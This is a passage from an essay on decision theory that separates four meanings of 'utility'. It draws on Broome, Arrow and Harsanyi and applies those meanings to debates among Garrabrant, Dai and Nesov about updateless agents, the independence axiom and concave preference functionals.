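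Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738. It implies that one unit of benefit for certain is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds this implausible. If the goodness of a day depended on how many hours someone spent thinking about philosophy, an hour for certain might well be better than an even chance of two hours or none. Bernoulli wasn't misled by the word "utility", since he wrote in Latin and called the quantity *emolumentum*. It became "utility" in the 1954 English translation.

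In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that we can square the von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new ones. In the holiday example, squaring lowers Bangkok from 3/4 to 9/16 and leaves Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the squares measure how good each holiday is, then the traveller who treats Bangkok as equal to a 3/4 chance of Cardiff is giving up average goodness, from 3/4 down to 9/16, to avoid risk. If the original numbers measure goodness, the same traveller doesn't mind risk. We can't tell from the traveller's choices between lotteries which set of numbers measures goodness.

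John Harsanyi disagreed with Arrow's view in 1975, arguing that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is, "as its name shows", a utility function, so its main purpose is to indicate how important various goals are to a person. Broome objects that this relies on what Harsanyi took the word to mean, though he thinks Harsanyi's own work contained a much better argument. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made the related objection that if wellbeing has a scale of its own, we need some reason to think it matches the scale we get from lotteries. Harsanyi could have stipulated that by "wellbeing" he meant the numbers from lotteries, but his critics would still have wanted to know whether those numbers matched the other scale.

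Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn problem, had already separated "classic" from "current" notions of measurable utility in the title of a 1954 article, listed in the bibliography of HET Website's *Expected Utility Hypothesis*. The same ambiguity appears in *On The Independence Axiom*, which separates ordinal utility from the von Neumann-Morgenstern kind but also describes the ordinal function as showing how good each outcome feels. The essay acknowledges that averaging how good outcomes feel would require more than an order. A measure of how good things are needs to be treated as a separate concept, as it is in Broome's account.

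### Four meanings

The exchange and its precedent in economics leave four things that "utility" might refer to.

Garrabrant would use "utility" for a function whose expectation ranks lotteries. The agent's answers to the calibration questions determine this function up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. Bernoulli's Hypothesis is the natural mistake, because "twice the utility gain" sounds like "twice the benefit". It's also easy to forget that an updateless agent's utilities in different worlds depend on how we divided its preferences into probability and utility.

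Another option is to call any numerical ranking of policies a utility function. Only the order matters, so we can apply any increasing function to the numbers. Their sizes don't show how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another, and they need not be averages of anything. We may also learn little about an agent from such a function. A commenter on *Review of AI Alignment Progress* expected that researchers would soon be able to write down a function for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, such that running the network amounts to minimising the function. But it would be a function of the network's weights and internal activity, so we would learn little from it about the network's goals, if it has any.

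A claim about the shape of a preference functional can depend on which version of the functional we picked. Garrabrant has been looking at weaker axioms since he rejected independence, and posted a question about concave functionals in April 2023. A functional is concave if the value of a mixture is never below the average of the values of its parts. Garrabrant sees concavity as a capacity for compromise, because an agent with a concave functional gets at least half the good from a 50% chance of getting what it wants.

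The couple's product isn't concave. Suppose one option gives each spouse 0.8 and another gives each of them 0.2. The products are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, but an even mixture gives each spouse 0.5 and has a product of 0.25. If we take square roots, the two options score 0.8 and 0.2, and the mixture scores 0.5, which is their average. The square root of the product is concave in general, and it ranks options the same way the product does. So even when the function we wrote down isn't concave, we still have to ask whether some concave function fits the agent's ranking.

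Some rankings cannot be represented by any concave function. Garrabrant's example is an agent that is indifferent between all chances of $X$ up to 50% and prefers higher chances above that. Any function that represents this ranking is flat up to 50% and then rises, so the value of an even mixture of no chance and certainty is below the average of their values.

Dai's question suggests a third meaning, in which "utility" is whatever represents value in the correct decision theory. This defines utility by its role, so until we know the theory, we don't know what fills that role or which changes to the numbers would matter. We also can't assume that we can find this kind of utility by calibration or average it over worlds. The broad meaning lets people keep using one word while the theory changes. But in this sense, saying that UDT has utility functions means only that agents using UDT value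 things, and Garrabrant couldn't use the word to say what he had given up.

Garrabrant also mentioned the meaning he personally cares about, in which the size of a utility tells us how to combine it with others and not how to choose between lotteries. He thinks this use is too rare to affect what people call things. To get the numbers, we need a way of comparing interests and a rule for combining them. The rule then determines which changes make no difference:

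- If we add the utilities, we can multiply them all by the same positive number, and add a different constant to each person's.
- If we multiply them, we can rescale each person's separately by a positive number, but we can't add constants.
- If we go by whoever has least, we can apply the same increasing function to everyone's.

The mistake to avoid is thinking that a person's choices between lotteries show how much that person's interests should count.

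Economists and moral philosophers need such a scale when they discuss equality. Broome calls a view prioritarian if it satisfies two main conditions. It must favour moving wellbeing from someone better off to someone worse off, as long as they don't change places, and its comparisons for any group must not depend on how well off everyone else is. If we treat each spouse's expected utility as wellbeing, the couple's rule satisfies both. For example, taking 0.1 from a spouse at 0.9 and giving it to one at 0.5 raises the product from 0.45 to 0.48. But the rule is prioritarian only if those numbers measure wellbeing, and Broome considers the choice of measure central to whether prioritarianism is credible.

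Combining interests by their size doesn't require violating independence. The couple could multiply their utilities within each world and then average the products over worlds. Boston would score 0.30 and Atlanta 0.18 whatever the chance of California, so they would always choose Boston as their fallback. They would then have an expected-utility function on cities in which each spouse's interests still count by their size. One critic of Garrabrant's proposal asked why an agent's preferences should change with its beliefs, as the couple's do when the chance of California changes. Multiplying within each world removes that dependence, but it also loses the fairness across worlds that the couple wanted.

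### Three agents

The table applies the four meanings to an agent that maximises average dollars and pays Omega, to Garrabrant's couple, and to the agent that judges each bet on the Ellsberg urn by the bet's lowest chance of winning.

| What "utility" refers to | Agent that pays Omega | Couple | Urn bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function whose expectation ranks lotteries | Yes, its dollars | No, if outcomes are cities | Yes for tickets with known odds; no for the urn |
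| Any numerical ranking of policies | Yes, average dollars | Yes, the product | Yes, the lowest chance of winning |
| Whatever represents value in the correct theory | Yes, if the theory allows expected utility | Only if the theory allows their preferences | Only if the theory allows sets of priors |
| A measure of how strongly interests count | Nothing to combine | Yes, one scale for each spouse | Nothing to combine |

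The verdict on the couple changes most. They have no expected-utility function on cities, although each spouse has one, and theirs is the only case in the table where the sizes of different people's utilities matter. The agent that pays Omega, by contrast, has an expected-utility function however outcomes are defined, as long as they include its money. But it has only one interest, so it has nothing to weigh that interest against.

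The same definition gives both verdicts on the urn bettor. A ticket with a 60% chance of winning has that chance under every prior the bettor considers, so its lowest expected utility is its expected utility. When the odds differ between priors, no single expectation fits all the bettor's bets. The bettor still uses a utility function $u$ to calculate each worst case, and replacing $u$ with $cu+d$, with $c$ positive, changes every worst case in the same way. Someone who sees $u$ in the formula could easily mistake the bettor for an expected utility maximiser.

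Two entries in the last row depend on how we interpret the worlds. If a prior measures how much an agent cares about each world, as Dai suggested, then the agent that pays Omega is combining interests after all. It adds up what happens after heads and what happens after tails, and the sizes of the two terms determine whether it pays. If we treat the urn bettor's possible urns as people with competing claims, its worst-case rule helps whoever is worst off. Similarly, Garrabrant thinks the developers of infra-Bayesianism see a concave functional mainly as a worst case over possible utility functions, while he sees it as a compromise.

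Garrabrant's example is an agent that strictly prefers a mixture, but an agent can lack an expected-utility function without having that preference. The rank-dependent agent in the switch game never strictly prefers to randomise, yet it has no expected-utility function over amounts of money. Under Garrabrant's definition, the word "utility" shouldn't be used for either agent.

### Restating the positions

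Each position is clearer without the bare word "utility":

- Garrabrant could say that an updateless agent can be rational without ranking lotteries by the expectation of any function on outcomes.
- Dai could say that a UDT agent has a function on vectors of world histories, that this function need not be a sum over worlds, and that the agent averages it over mathematical uncertainty.
- Nesov could say that choosing one policy from a fixed prior gives an agent no reason to rank policies by an expectation.

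All three statements could be true. Anyone who means how well someone's life is going can follow Broome's advice and say "good" or "wellbeing".

They would still disagree about whether a rational agent may violate independence. Calling the product a preference functional instead of a utility function wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks the couple should ignore California once Bob has lost the job. A definition also doesn't supply the notion of coherence that Nesov thinks any decision theory needs.

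Whether Dai's remark about stability holds also depends on what he meant by "utility function". Suppose the couple could build a successor to act for them. By their own ranking, they can do no better than a successor that follows their best policy, unless someone rewards them for building a different kind, so they have no reason to give it a different ranking. The same is true of any agent with a fixed ranking of policies, as long as its prior covers the situations its successor will face. The couple therefore look like a counterexample if Dai meant only expected-utility functions, but they are an example of what he was describing if he included any function on vectors.

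We would need a stricter test of stability to rule the couple out, such as the April 2026 post's test, which covers every possible set-up for choosing a successor. People may also disagree about how much stability to want. One commenter on McCluskey's post was happy for their values to change moderately, and another noted that an agent with stable values may be impossible to correct.

How to handle mathematical uncertainty also remains unsettled, since Dai used expected utility there only as a placeholder. If the couple are right to value a coin toss between Atlanta and Boston, they need either a reason to treat three unknown digits of pi differently or a rule that treats the coin and the digits the same way.
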